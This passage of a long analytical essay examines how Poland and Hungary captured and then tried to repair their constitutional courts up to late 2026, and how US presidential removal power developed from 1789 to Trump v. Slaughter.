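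In 2019, Poland's Supreme Court, where older judges were still in the majority, ruled that the new Council was "not an impartial and independent body" (Notes from Poland, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*, 2026), but the Council continued to propose judges.

Controlling the Council affects more of the judiciary than filling one court does, partly because it requires no purge. Judges retire, die and win promotion every year, and each vacancy goes through the Council. Even judges with the permanent tenure Hamilton defended need the Council's approval for promotion, since tenure protects only the post they already hold.

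By March 2026 the Council had proposed more than 3,000 serving judges, about 30 percent of the judiciary. That is a little under 4 percent of the bench a year since 2018. Wójcik, writing when the total was about 2,700, breaks it down:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Judges already in office whom the Council promoted | 1,200 |
| Trainee judges, court clerks and others who came up through the court system | 1,000 |
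| Prosecutors, attorneys and legal advisers without judicial experience | 400 |
| Supreme Court judges | 55 |

These figures measure the Council's reach but are little evidence of the judges' loyalty. Most of the second group would have become judges under any council, and many of the 3,000 mostly hear debt and divorce cases. The Supreme Court appointments are more significant, because the 55 were a majority of its 94 judges and included its president, Małgorzata Manowska.

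### The Supreme Court's judges and its new chambers

New judges could take over the Supreme Court only if seats became vacant. A bill of July 2017 would have allowed the government to retire the entire court, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Systemic Threats to the Rule of Law in Poland*, but Duda vetoed it. The version he signed in December lowered the retirement age from 70 to 65, as Hungary had lowered its judges' retirement age in 2011. The change affected more than a third of sitting judges, including the court's first president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose constitutional term ran until 2020.

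Judges past the new retirement age could stay only if President Duda agreed. EUbusiness reported that the European Commission objected to powers to extend a judge's mandate beyond retirement age. Such powers recreate the renewable appointments that Hamilton feared, and the renewal comes just when a judge is senior enough to handle the most important cases.

In October 2018, a few months after the first judges had to leave, the EU's Court of Justice issued an interim order to restore them. Parliament complied before the end of the year, and the judges went back to work. In Hungary, the same court had ruled only after most of the judges had gone, and few returned. In June 2019, the court ruled that the Polish law had violated judicial independence. Gersdorf served out her term, but the victory lasted less than two years because Manowska succeeded her in 2020.

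The government had more success creating seats. In 2018 it added two chambers to the Supreme Court, both made up entirely of judges the new Council had proposed. One of them, the Disciplinary Chamber, could punish judges and remove them from office, which gave every Polish judge a reason to think about who might hear a complaint against them.

The other, the Chamber of Extraordinary Control and Public Affairs, became the only court that could remove a judge from a case for lack of independence. It also heard appeals from candidates the Council had rejected. Polish law barred other courts from reviewing appointments, so anyone who objected to the Council's choices had to bring the case before judges the Council had chosen.

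In April 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber's cases against judges. On 14 July 2021 the captured Constitutional Tribunal ruled that such orders did not bind Poland, using its authority to defend the government's hold on other courts. The next day the EU court issued its final judgment against the disciplinary system. It later fined Poland more than a million euros a day for disobedience, according to Courthouse News. In 2022 the government replaced the chamber with a new Chamber of Professional Responsibility.

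### What the European courts held about the Tribunal

A company that grows turf brought the leading case. Boar and deer had damaged its fields, and a government regulation limited its compensation. The company complained to the Constitutional Tribunal that the regulation was unconstitutional. In July 2017 a five-judge panel, with Muszyński in charge of the case, voted three to two to close the proceedings without deciding whether the regulation was constitutional.

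In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Xero Flor* that the panel was not a "tribunal established by law". The court's three-step test asks whether the appointment clearly broke domestic law, whether the rule broken was fundamental to choosing judges, and whether domestic courts could examine and remedy the fault. For the first step, the court relied on the Tribunal's own rulings of 2015 and 2016. It gave almost no weight to the October 2017 ruling in the judges' favour, noting that two of those judges had helped decide it. On the last step, the Polish government conceded that no such procedure existed.

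The company received 3,418 euros for its legal costs but no compensation for its turf, because the court could not know how a lawful panel would have decided. The judgment formally concerned only Muszyński, but its reasoning applied equally to the other two disputed judges, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2021) pointed out. In November 2021, on an application from the justice minister in his role as prosecutor general, the Tribunal responded by ruling that the European court had no power to review the election of the Tribunal's judges.

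The EU's Court of Justice went further on 18 December 2025, in a case the European Commission had brought against Poland over two of the Tribunal's rulings. The first was the July 2021 ruling on interim orders. In the second, issued on 7 October 2021 at the request of the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, the Tribunal rejected the power of Polish courts under EU law to review how judges had been appointed. The EU court held that both rulings violated EU law. It also held that the Tribunal as a whole was not an independent and impartial tribunal, because the appointments of the three judges in 2015 and of Przyłębska as president in 2016 had broken fundamental rules.

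Kida and Romanowski reply that no treaty gives the EU court authority over a national constitutional court, and that the court misread the events of 2015. Three of the fifteen seats were filled irregularly, but the finding about the president bears on the whole Tribunal, because the president decides which judges hear a case and a fault in choosing the president can affect every panel. None of the original three was still on the Tribunal by December 2025, but the judgment also covers their successors, according to Verfassungsblog's *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (2025).

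### Judgments from irregularly appointed judges

Irregularly appointed judges have convicted defendants, divided estates and settled debts. If all their judgments were void, people who had relied on them in good faith would lose what they had won, but upholding every judgment would let a government break the appointment rules and keep the benefit.

The difficulty grows when judges sit in panels. If 30 percent of judges owe their posts to the reshaped Council and panels of three are drawn at random, the chance that a panel includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. On the Supreme Court, where 55 of 94 judges are in this group, the same calculation gives about 93 percent. Real panels are not random, because judges belong to particular chambers, but a losing party will often be able to object to at least one judge on the panel.

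In a Poznań case over money due under a contract, one side asked for the judge's removal because the new Council had recommended her. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which held in March 2026 that the Council's involvement was not enough by itself, even where rejected candidates had no effective appeal. A court must decide whether the circumstances as a whole created a real risk of interference by another branch of the state (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Rule of law*, 2026).

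This protects the former trainee whom any council would have approved. It also avoids removing so many judges from courts already short of staff, which Maciej Gutowski, a law professor in Poznań, told Polskie Radio could cause a breakdown. But each court that hears an objection decides for itself, so two courts could disagree about the same judge. The EU court therefore told Poland to legislate. The European Court of Human Rights had already required this in *Wałęsa v. Poland* in November 2023, and had required Poland to settle whether these judges' judgments have legal effect.

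The Constitutional Tribunal's rulings change the law for everyone. In 2020 a panel that included disputed judges tightened Poland's abortion law, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found the panel's composition unlawful. Other rulings had little to do with politics, and some helped pensioners. Krzysztof Izdebski, a lawyer at the Stefan Batory Foundation, told XYZ that rulings with disputed judges had no legal force, but he wanted a properly composed bench to re-examine those that had benefited citizens rather than let them lapse automatically.

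Poland still has no general rule for the ordinary courts. At the end of November 2026, President Nawrocki vetoed a bill on the status of the roughly 3,000 judges and their rulings. According to Notes from Poland, he argued that the bill would "divide judges into better and worse" and undermine his power to appoint them.

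## Undoing a captured court: Poland since 2023 and Hungary since April 2026

Long terms let judges outlast the government that chose them, including judges chosen for their loyalty. Law and Justice lost its majority in Poland in October 2023 and Fidesz lost power in Hungary in April 2026, but the judges they had put on the constitutional courts stayed. The new governments could leave these judges in place and risk having laws struck down, or they could use a power they had condemned for years and remove the judges early.

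Waiting for judges' terms to end would have taken a long time in Hungary. The Constitutional Court has 15 judges, all nominated in the Fidesz years to 12-year terms. One term was due to end in November 2026 and up to four more late in 2028. A government that took office in 2026 and left the rules alone would have chosen about five of the 15 by the 2030 election.

### Poland: a majority without the president

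Donald Tusk's coalition came to power in December 2023 with 248 of the 460 seats in the Sejm. Amending the constitution takes two thirds of the votes there, and overriding a presidential veto takes three fifths, or 276 if everyone votes. President Andrzej Duda was aligned with the opposition, as is Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded him in August 2025.

In 2024 parliament passed three acts meant to repair the courts. One would have let judges elect the 15 judges on the National Council of the Judiciary, as they had until 2017. The other two would have given the Constitutional Tribunal new rules and stripped legal effect from those of its rulings in which the disputed judges of 2015 had taken part. President Duda referred all three to the Tribunal instead of signing them, and it struck them down. Such a referral is stronger than a veto because the Sejm cannot override the Tribunal's ruling. The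 referrals also left the Tribunal to rule on laws about its own membership and past rulings.

The coalition's other tactic was to ignore the Tribunal. From March 2024 the government stopped publishing its rulings, as Beata Szydło's government had done with unwelcome ones in 2016, and for more than two years the Sejm filled none of the seats that fell vacant. The coalition avoided complicity in the captured court this way, but it also left the court entirely to judges Law and Justice had chosen.

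In March 2026 the Sejm changed course and elected six judges. Nawrocki swore in two of them and refused the other four. The Tribunal had already held in December 2015 that the president must swear in anyone the Sejm has validly elected. Duda's office could at least answer that rival judges already held the seats, but nobody else had a claim to the four seats in 2026.

Whatever Nawrocki's reasons for accepting two of the six judges, their oaths gave the Tribunal enough members for a full-bench ruling, which requires at least 11. It had nine judges while the six seats were empty, and the two oaths brought it to 11. Law and Justice had chosen nine of them. Even if all six had joined, the coalition would have had only six of the 15 judges, two short of a majority.

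The Council was a better target because the four-year terms of its judge members were running out, so the coalition did not have to remove anyone. The coalition could not change the 2017 law that let the Sejm choose these members, so it arranged for judges to vote before the Sejm chose. The Tribunal ruled in the dispute, K 3/26, on 12 May and also ordered the election to stop. The Sejm elected the 15 members anyway on 15 May.

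Ignoring a constitutional court is an awkward way to restore the rule of law, but the coalition could point to a December 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice that the Tribunal was not an independent court. Szydło had no such judgment when she defied a bench of twelve validly elected judges. The distinction convinces only people who accept the EU court's authority over the Tribunal. Law and Justice does not, so Poland has no body that both sides recognise as entitled to settle the dispute.

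The law also does not require the vote among judges. A future majority in the Sejm could skip it and pick its own 15 members under the statute that Law and Justice wrote.

A new Council affects future appointments but not the roughly 3,000 judges whom the old one proposed, and Nawrocki vetoed the bill on their status at the end of November. The Venice Commission had examined a draft of such a law in March 2026. According to a paper by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the Commission's opinion was that protection from removal is valuable only as a means of securing the rule of law, but that long and impeccable service can legitimise an appointment that began irregularly. The second point favours most of the 3,000 judges, and their case grows slightly stronger each year the dispute continues.

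### Hungary: two thirds, and a president who would not resign

The Hungarian election of 12 April 2026 gave Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, the two-thirds majority that Tusk never had. On election night Magyar called on eight senior office-holders to resign by 31 May or face removal by legal means, but none resigned. The eight included President Tamás Sulyok, the chief justice, the prosecutor general and Péter Polt, the president of the Constitutional Court and a former prosecutor general.

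Sulyok, a constitutional lawyer and former head of the Constitutional Court, acted before the government had published anything. On 29 May, in *Question (and sub-questions) addressed to the European Commission for Democracy through Law* (2026), he asked the Venice Commission whether a parliament that elected a president may remove him without a finding that he broke the law. He also asked the Constitutional Court whether constitutional amendments could end the terms of public officials.

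The court never answered. Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), an essay by the constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski, reports that seven of its judges asked on 19 June to withdraw from the case because of a conflict of interest, and that Polt then took it off the agenda. The conflict was clear, since the judges also had fixed terms. If all seven had withdrawn, a full bench of 15 would have been reduced to eight, short of the two thirds the court needs to decide anything. Chronowski adds that the question was premature, because since 1990 the court has interpreted the constitution in the abstract only when a concrete problem already exists, and no amendment was yet before Parliament.

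The government published its draft on 22 June, and Parliament adopted it on 13 July as the Seventeenth Amendment. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, calls it the most far-reaching reform since Fidesz wrote the present constitution in 2011. The amendment ended Sulyok's term the day after it came into force. Parliament was to elect a successor to serve until a new constitution takes effect, or for five years at most.

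The amendment restored the Constitutional Court's age limit of 70, which Fidesz had abolished in 2013, and cut the terms of new judges from 12 years to nine, without re-election. The judges again choose their own president, a power Fidesz had moved to Parliament. The court also regained the power to review laws on taxes and public finances, which Fidesz had largely taken away. Ordinary court judges gained a larger role in nominating the chief justice and the head of the judicial office, whose terms fell from nine years to six.

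### How many judges the amendment removed

Published counts differ. Gizińska gives four, but according to Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026), the Fidesz parliamentary group gave five in its submission to the Venice Commission. Parliament's election of five new judges on a single day in September adds to the confusion, because one of those seats was about to open anyway.

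| Judge | Left the court | Reason | Effect of the amendment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csaba Hende | July 2026 | No longer eligible to stand for Parliament | Yes |
| Péter Polt, Mária Haszonicsné Ádám, Miklós Juhász, Zoltán Lomnici | 1 September 2026 | Age limit of 70 | Yes |
| Ágnes Czine | Mid-November 2026 | End of a 12-year term | No |

The age limit therefore removed four judges, and the amendment as a whole removed five. The fifth was Hende, who had been a member of parliament from 2002 to 2025. Kovács (2026) explains in *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt* that the amendment limits members of parliament to three terms and also ends the mandate of any constitutional judge who can no longer stand for Parliament. When the draft came out, Windisch (2026) reported in *Polt Péterrel együtt négy alkotmánybírót cserél le egy csapásra a Tisza*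 that Hende would stay. Parliament adopted the amendment three weeks after that report, and he was off the court before the end of July.

Tisza filled all six seats. On 27 July, parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a professor of international and constitutional law, to Hende's seat by 138 votes to six. *Alkotmánybíróvá választották a Tisza öt jelöltjét* (Molnár, 2026) reports that it elected five more judges on 15 September by 137 to six: Chronowski; a presiding judge of the Kúria; the former head of the Kúria's civil division; a professor of criminal law; and Miklós Ligeti, the legal director of Transparency International in Hungary. Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally took no part in either vote. The new judges came from universities, the courts and an anti-corruption group, whereas one of Fidesz's early choices came straight from the party's parliamentary benches.

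Six of 15 seats is not a majority, but if the four terms that began in late 2016 end on schedule in 2028, Tisza can reach ten before the next election, twice as many as it could by waiting.

### What the old judges did

Fidesz challenged the amendment, including its age limit, in the Constitutional Court. On 17 August the court dismissed all the petitions, mainly because it had no jurisdiction to examine them (Sereg 2026, *Nem feküdt keresztbe az Alkotmánybíróság a Tisza-kormány vitatott intézkedései előtt*). Fidesz had imposed that limit on the court's jurisdiction in 2013.

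Fourteen of the 15 judges at the time were nominees of the Fidesz years, including the four who were about to lose their seats to the age limit. The fifteenth was Sonnevend. Népszava's *Nyári szünet* (2026) notes that he took part, so he helped to dismiss a challenge to the amendment that had opened his seat. Two of Poland's disputed judges did something similar in 2017 on a panel of five. Sonnevend was one of 15, but he should still have recused himself. Fidesz had boycotted his election for this reason, saying that Parliament should wait until the court had dealt with Hende's departure (RTL, *Sonnevend Pál választotta alkotmánybírónak a parlament, a Fidesz–KDNP nem szavazott*, 2026).

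The judges elected Sonnevend president of the court by secret ballot on 2 November, for a three-year term, according to infoGyőr's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság új elnöke* (2026). Czine was still a member, so the bench had ten judges from the Fidesz years and five chosen by Tisza. If Sonnevend needed a majority of all 15, at least three of the ten must have voted for him.

The case for purging a captured court assumes that its judges will obstruct the new government. These judges declined to protect Sulyok, threw out Fidesz's petitions and probably helped to elect Tisza's first appointee as their president. Perhaps many of them were more independent than their critics thought, and followed the 2013 rule because it was the law. Or perhaps they defer to whoever holds two thirds of Parliament, and would check Magyar no more than they checked Viktor Orbán. They may also have feared removal,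 since a majority that has just ended five judges' terms can end others. The votes fit all three explanations, but none of them suggests that the court was about to block the new government's programme.

### The defence of removal

Chronowski's essay, published two days after the vote, is the fullest defence of ending Sulyok's term. She asks whether it is "a kind of 'militant rule-of-law' provision", adapting a phrase from the jurist András Sajó. The phrase echoes "militant democracy", the idea that a democracy may restrict people who would use its freedoms to abolish it. Similarly, a state recovering from the abuse of law might temporarily suspend some legal guarantees to restore the rest.

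She gives several reasons for thinking that Sulyok's removal qualifies. The amendment has a stated purpose and applies only until the new constitution. Tisza had promised the removal in its manifesto. And Sulyok had, in her view, forfeited his claim to be a neutral guardian. In spring 2025 he signed, without comment, an amendment that let a minister suspend the citizenship of dual nationals with no legal remedy and laid the ground for banning Budapest Pride. He turned to the Constitutional Court and the Venice Commission only when his own job was at risk.

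The manifesto point has some force, because a new constitution was not a prominent issue in Fidesz's 2010 campaign, while Hungarians who voted for Tisza could know what it planned to do about the president. About 70 percent of poll respondents also supported removing him. But if an office is meant to restrain the majority, its holder's tenure cannot depend on the majority's approval.

Her weakest argument is that the clause does not single out one person. She says that Sulyok was free to be a candidate again, and that true made-to-measure laws are disguised as general ones, while this one targets him openly. The freedom to stand was worthless, because the majority that had just dismissed him would choose the successor. Targeting him openly is more honest, but the clause is still aimed at one man. Her definition also fits Hende's removal rather well, since a general rule about eligibility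 for Parliament removed exactly one sitting judge when it was applied.

She also points to precedents from 2013, when Fidesz wrote clauses into the constitution confirming that the terms of the chief justice, András Baka, and the data protection commissioner had ended early. European courts ruled against Hungary over both removals. Chronowski accepts this but answers that those clauses damaged the rule of law, while the new one helps to restore it. That distinction depends on purpose, and someone has to judge whether the declared purpose is the real one, since Fidesz also said it was completing an unfinished change of regime.

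Chronowski joined the Constitutional Court two months after the essay, as one of Tisza's nominees. The court that will have to apply the amendment therefore includes one of its advocates, though this does not make her reasoning worse.

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee made a more careful version of the defence in a paper written after the deadline for resignations had passed. It argues that tenure exists so that office-holders can resist the government, so protecting someone who spent years doing the opposite preserves the damage. The committee would still allow removal only under certain conditions. The state must explain what each person did and why that person cannot be trusted in future, and belonging to the other political camp does not count as a reason. There must be no milder measure available, and the public must have a real say. The replacement must be chosen under better rules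 than those that produced the problem.

The paper also describes a proposal by the philosopher János Kis for a single-use constitutional rule that would list the office-holders to be removed, give the reasons, and lapse after their removal. Kis prefers this to a sham reorganisation, the method Fidesz had used against Baka. Sulyok had indicated that he would sign Tisza's laws as well. Kis replies that this alone disqualifies him, because a president who signs every law he is sent is not guarding the constitution. The reply is logical, but it leaves Sulyok with no defence, since he would be treated as an obstacle if he resisted the government and as lacking integrity if he cooperated.

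### The objections

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), published while the amendment was still a draft, agrees that the new government has a mandate to undo the stacking of state institutions with Fidesz loyalists, but objects to the missing safeguards. The constitution already had a procedure for impeaching a president, with a hearing before the Constitutional Court, and the government chose to change the constitution instead. Human Rights Watch compares the age limit with the lower retirement age that Fidesz adopted in 2011, which the EU's Court of Justice condemned.

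The government has a fair reason for not using impeachment, which requires proof that the president intentionally broke the constitution or the law. The complaint against Sulyok was mostly that he had done nothing. He would also have been tried by judges whom Fidesz had chosen, nearly half of whom had just declared a conflict of interest in a related case. But the government could have taken a less drastic course by writing a new removal procedure, with a stated ground, a hearing and an independent panel, and using it on Sulyok. That might have taken months and might have failed, but a removal procedure protects the person facing it only if it can fail.

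The objection about speed is harder to answer, because the public had five days to comment. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) notes that Hungarian law requires at least eight days for drafts of ordinary acts and decrees. The committee had argued earlier that exceptional removals could be justified, but according to Gizińska it joined the critics of this one. The committee and Human Rights Watch believe that a one-off clause gives later majorities a precedent for cutting short any term they like.

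Part of the government's case for haste was that Sulyok could obstruct it, as the president had in Poland. The Helsinki Committee notes that the EU agreed to release funds to Poland on the promise of reforms, which then stalled because of the president. A Hungarian president has less power to obstruct, since the same two-thirds majority that can amend the constitution can also elect judges and pass cardinal laws without bargaining. The one serious danger was that the Budget Council, which had members from the Fidesz years, could veto the budget, and the president could dissolve Parliament if no budget passed by the end of March. But the Seventeenth Amendment also abolished the Council's veto. That change removed the danger without altering the presidency, which makes Sulyok's removal look less necessary.

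According to Chronowski, Sulyok argues that the government wanted him gone because he might veto laws or send them for review. A president who can lose office over a political disagreement, or over his silence, will hesitate to use those powers. Hamilton made the same point about threats to judges, and it is correct whatever one thinks of Sulyok's record. It applies more strongly to his successor, who owes the post to Tisza and knows how Sulyok lost it.

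Fidesz calls the amendment "constitutional revenge", and one of its leading members, Gergely Gulyás, spoke of the "beheading" of the Constitutional Court. In its submission to the Venice Commission, Fidesz also objects to the limit on parliamentary terms, which will stop 22 of its 52 members from standing again. The limit applies to every party but affects Tisza far less, because Tisza is new. The protest may be right, even if it is hard to take at face value from the party that retired 274 judges at once and removed Baka. If it was wrong to end Baka's term by constitutional clause, it was wrong because of what tenure is for, and that reason still applies when the office-holder is less admirable.

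### Telling repair from capture

In *Special Feature*, Sadurski (2026), a legal scholar with no sympathy for Orbán, says that Magyar has decided "to fight fire with fire", but leaves open whether this bodes well for Hungarian democracy. He reports that Tisza won 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote, and that Fidesz won 67.8 percent of the seats with the same vote share in 2022. Under this electoral system, a little over half the vote is enough to win the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the constitution, and both sides have now done so. A principle that lets any two-thirds majority dismiss the other side's appointees would therefore be used often. Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola's Latin American data support this expectation, since courts that had lost many judges in the past went on losing them.

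Repair can't be reliably told from capture by asking whether a measure is a general rule or targets particular people. Fidesz's retirement age for judges was a general rule, and so were the rules that removed Hende and Polt. A general rule becomes a purge when it applies at once to people already in office. The new government's age limit could have applied only to new judges, like Britain's in 1959, but then it would have removed nobody. In a memorandum quoted in Gondola's *Lejárt négy alkotmánybíró megbízatása kedden* (2026), the government defends the limit as the return of a rule that had stood from the court's creation until 2013, when Fidesz dropped it to keep its own judges in place. That is a better defence than Fidesz had for retiring judges at 62, because a government that only restores the old age can't choose one to suit its targets. The defence is weaker for the judges who joined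 after 2013 and had good reason to expect a full term.

A more informative test is whether the new rules bind the majority that made them, and Tisza does well on it. The court can again strike down its tax and budget laws, and Parliament no longer picks the court's president. The judges Parliament elected have nine-year terms and will leave at 70. Nearly all of Fidesz's changes loosened the limits on its own majority. A government that wanted a compliant court would be unlikely to restore its power over the budget, although it could expect friendly judges to use that power gently.

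The amendment falls short on the most important point, which is who fills the empty seats. Until 2010, an all-party committee nominated the judges. Tisza restored the former age limit, term length and method of choosing the president, but it filled six seats with its own nominees, without a single vote from Fidesz. The Helsinki Committee had warned against this, arguing that a repair must not use the rules that caused the decline.

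Tisza's supporters could reply that it is impossible to share the choice with a party that refuses to vote. Under the old committee, Fidesz could have kept the seats empty indefinitely. But there are ways to prevent this. For example, judges or universities could propose candidates, or the opposition could get a fixed share of the seats with no veto over the rest. Venezuela's interim government, which has a far worse record, at least reached an agreement with part of the opposition before setting out to replace its whole Supreme Tribunal.

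By the same test, Poland's coalition did better with the Council than with the Tribunal. It waited for the Council members' terms to end and let judges vote first. It also waited for vacancies on the Tribunal, but then filled six of them using its own majority, as the constitution allows and as Law and Justice had done. The coalition removed no judge early, but this was partly because it had no power to, and nobody can know what Tusk would have done with a two-thirds majority.

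Poland's restraint has slowed the repair of its courts. Three years after the change of government, the Tribunal still has a majority of judges chosen by Law and Justice, and the status of some 3,000 other judges is unresolved. Hungary changed the leadership of its court in under seven months. Tisza has promised a new constitution after wide consultation, and the new text could give the opposition a say in choosing judges. If it does, the six seats will look like a transitional measure, but if Tisza keeps the present method, they will look like the start of another one-party court, even if its judges are better.

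The Venice Commission may influence that choice. It first planned to treat Sulyok's request as urgent, but moved it to the ordinary procedure on 13 July, the day Parliament voted, and later postponed it from October. At the Hungarian government's request, it is now also looking at how to make the new constitution, according to Sereg (2026), in *Nemcsak Sulyok Tamás, hanem a Tisza-kormány kérdéseire is válaszol a Velencei Bizottság*. It had adopted no opinion as of 27 November and is due to consider one at its session on 11 and 12 December. The opinion will be advisory and comes too late to keep Sulyok in office, but the rules for choosing the next judges are still open.

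## The American president's power to dismiss: from 1789 to Trump v. Slaughter

The US Constitution says how the president and the Senate appoint federal officers, but apart from impeachment it has no rule for dismissing them. Federal judges have tenure, so the gap affects officers who carry out the laws, from cabinet secretaries and regulators down to postmasters. Since 1789 Americans have argued over whether the president may dismiss these officers without giving a reason ("at will"), or whether Congress may grant them for-cause protection, which limits dismissal to specified grounds such as neglect of duty.

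On 29 June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. They adopted the core of the unitary executive theory, the view that all executive power in the United States belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who exercise it. A good part of the 101 pages of opinions concerns what Congress did in the summer of 1789.

### The debate of 1789

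The first Congress had to create the executive departments, starting with Foreign Affairs. The draft bill made the department's head "removable by the President", and the House debated those words for days. Some members thought the Senate had to consent to a dismissal because it had consented to the appointment, as Hamilton had assumed in Federalist No. 77. Others thought Congress could give the power to whomever it liked, and a few thought impeachment was the only way to remove anyone. Madison led a fourth group, which held that the Constitution already gave the president this power as part of "the executive power". He wanted a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officers up to the president, and from the president to the public.

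Madison's group first defended the draft's wording and then turned against it, because it could be read as Congress granting the president a power he would otherwise lack. The group persuaded the House to replace it with a clause on who should keep the department's papers if the president removed its head. The Senate agreed, and Congress did much the same for the War and Treasury departments.

This outcome, known as the Decision of 1789, meant that the president could dismiss a department head without asking the Senate. The three dissenters in *Slaughter* believe that whether Congress could require him to have a good reason is a separate question. The majority thinks it is the same question, because if removal is part of the executive power, Congress can no more limit it than it can limit the power to pardon.

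Both sides quote the law professor Saikrishna Prakash. The majority cites a 2023 article in which he and Aditya Bamzai conclude that the laws of 1789 implicitly endorsed a constitutional power of removal. The dissenters cite his 2006 article, which found that Congress had not endorsed the view that it lacked authority to modify that power. The two findings are compatible, and together they favour the dissenters on what Congress decided. Jed Shugerman, a legal historian whom the dissenters also cite, calls the episode "the indecisions of 1789" and thinks the ambiguity was strategic.

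The majority has better evidence about what Madison himself believed, since he told the House that it had "no right to diminish or modify" the executive power. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1807 that the 1789 decision had treated the president's removal power as fixed in the Constitution. But a vote on a clause about papers cannot show how many members shared Madison's reasons.

The record for the rest of the nineteenth century is just as mixed. Andrew Jackson dismissed hundreds of officials for personal and partisan reasons, and even his fiercest critics conceded that he had the power to do so. But one of them, Senator Daniel Webster, argued in 1835 that Congress could protect district attorneys and customs collectors from dismissal except for misbehaviour. In 1867 Congress, in conflict with President Andrew Johnson, passed a law requiring the Senate's consent for most dismissals,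 and kept it for twenty years.

In 1887, the year of the repeal, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. The president could dismiss its five members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress later used this formula for many other commissions.

### The postmaster and the trade commissioner

The first major case on removal began when President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Myers sued for back pay and lost. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that a president who must see that the laws are faithfully executed has to be able to remove people "for whom he can not continue to be responsible".

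Taft wrote as if the president could dismiss any executive officer at will, but the 1876 law had only given the Senate a share in dismissals, which made postmasters depend on both the president and the Senate. A for-cause rule, by contrast, weakens the president's control over an official without formally giving that control to anyone else.

Such a rule reached the Court nine years later. William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress had set up in 1914 to police unfair competition. Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal and dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) all nine justices ruled against Roosevelt. Justice George Sutherland wrote that the commission's work was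 partly legislative and partly judicial, so Humphrey had exercised "no part of the executive power". He added an argument Hamilton had used for judges, that an official who serves at another person's pleasure cannot be relied on to stay independent of that person's will.

The Humphrey ruling, which stopped Roosevelt from dismissing a commissioner, seems to have angered him at least as much as the Court's decision the same day to strike down the National Industrial Recovery Act. Rexford Tugwell, one of his advisers, later thought that Humphrey may have done more than any other decision of 1935 to provoke the court-packing plan, Roosevelt's attempt to appoint six justices.

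### How the Court narrowed the 1935 ruling

The table lists the main cases, as the opinions in *Slaughter* recount them.

| Case | Official | Limit on dismissal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Myers*, 1926 | Postmaster | Senate had to consent | Limit invalid |
| *Humphrey's Executor*, 1935 | Trade commissioner | Three listed grounds | Limit valid |
| *Wiener*, 1958 | Member of a war claims commission | None stated, but the Court inferred one | Dismissal unlawful |
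| *Morrison v. Olson*, 1988 | Independent counsel | Good cause | Limit valid |
| *Free Enterprise Fund*, 2010 | Members of an accounting oversight board | Cause, as judged by commissioners who were themselves protected | Limit invalid |
| *Seila Law*, 2020 | Single director of the consumer finance agency | Three listed grounds | Limit invalid |
| *Slaughter*, 2026 | Trade commissioner | Three listed grounds | Limit invalid |

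The independent counsel in *Morrison* was clearly a check on the executive, a prosecutor who investigated alleged crimes by its senior members. The Court upheld, by seven votes to one, the counsel's protection from removal. Chief Justice William Rehnquist abandoned Sutherland's categories of power and asked whether the limit on removal kept the president from doing his constitutional job. He thought it did not, because the executive branch could still remove a counsel who misbehaved.

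Antonin Scalia dissented alone. He read the Constitution as giving the president all of the executive power, and he regarded prosecution as executive if anything is. He also remarked that his colleagues had swept *Humphrey's Executor* "into the dustbin of repudiated constitutional principles". That was an exaggeration, because the majority kept the result of that case, but it did abandon the original reasoning. Rehnquist's opinion conceded that people would now regard the FTC's powers, even those of 1935, as at least partly executive.

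Chief Justice John Roberts then wrote the two rulings that confined it further. *Free Enterprise Fund* ended the use of two layers of removal protection between an official and the president, and *Seila Law* ended protection for an official who ran an agency alone. In *Seila Law*, Roberts and two colleagues suggested that Congress could fix the problem by putting a commission in charge of the agency, as it had with the FTC. Six years later, Roberts's opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* ruled out that solution.

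### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, and no more than three members may come from one party. Donald Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. When he returned to office in January 2025, he chose a new chair, and the previous one, Lina Khan, resigned, as is customary. Her departure left two Republicans and two Democrats while Trump's nominee for the fifth seat awaited Senate confirmation.

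By waiting for that confirmation, Trump could have gained a three-to-two majority and control of the commission's decisions, as Roosevelt eventually gained control of the Court by waiting. Instead, he dismissed both Democrats in March 2025, which gave him control at once and removed the members who could dissent. He did not accuse them of any of the three listed faults, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

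The lower courts sided with Slaughter because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same commission and the same statutory wording. The Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement in 2025 while it considered the case. According to the ABA Journal, it had already issued emergency orders that let Trump dismiss members of three other bodies. When the Court issued its final ruling, fifteen months after her dismissal, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans.

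### The majority's argument

Stripped of its history, Roberts's opinion for the Supreme Court comes down to this:

1. The Constitution places the executive power in one person, the president.
2. Officials who carry out the laws use the president's power and have none of their own.
3. Voters can hold the president responsible for how officials use that power only if he controls those officials.
4. He controls them only if he can dismiss them at will.
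5. Congress therefore may not forbid him to dismiss them without cause.

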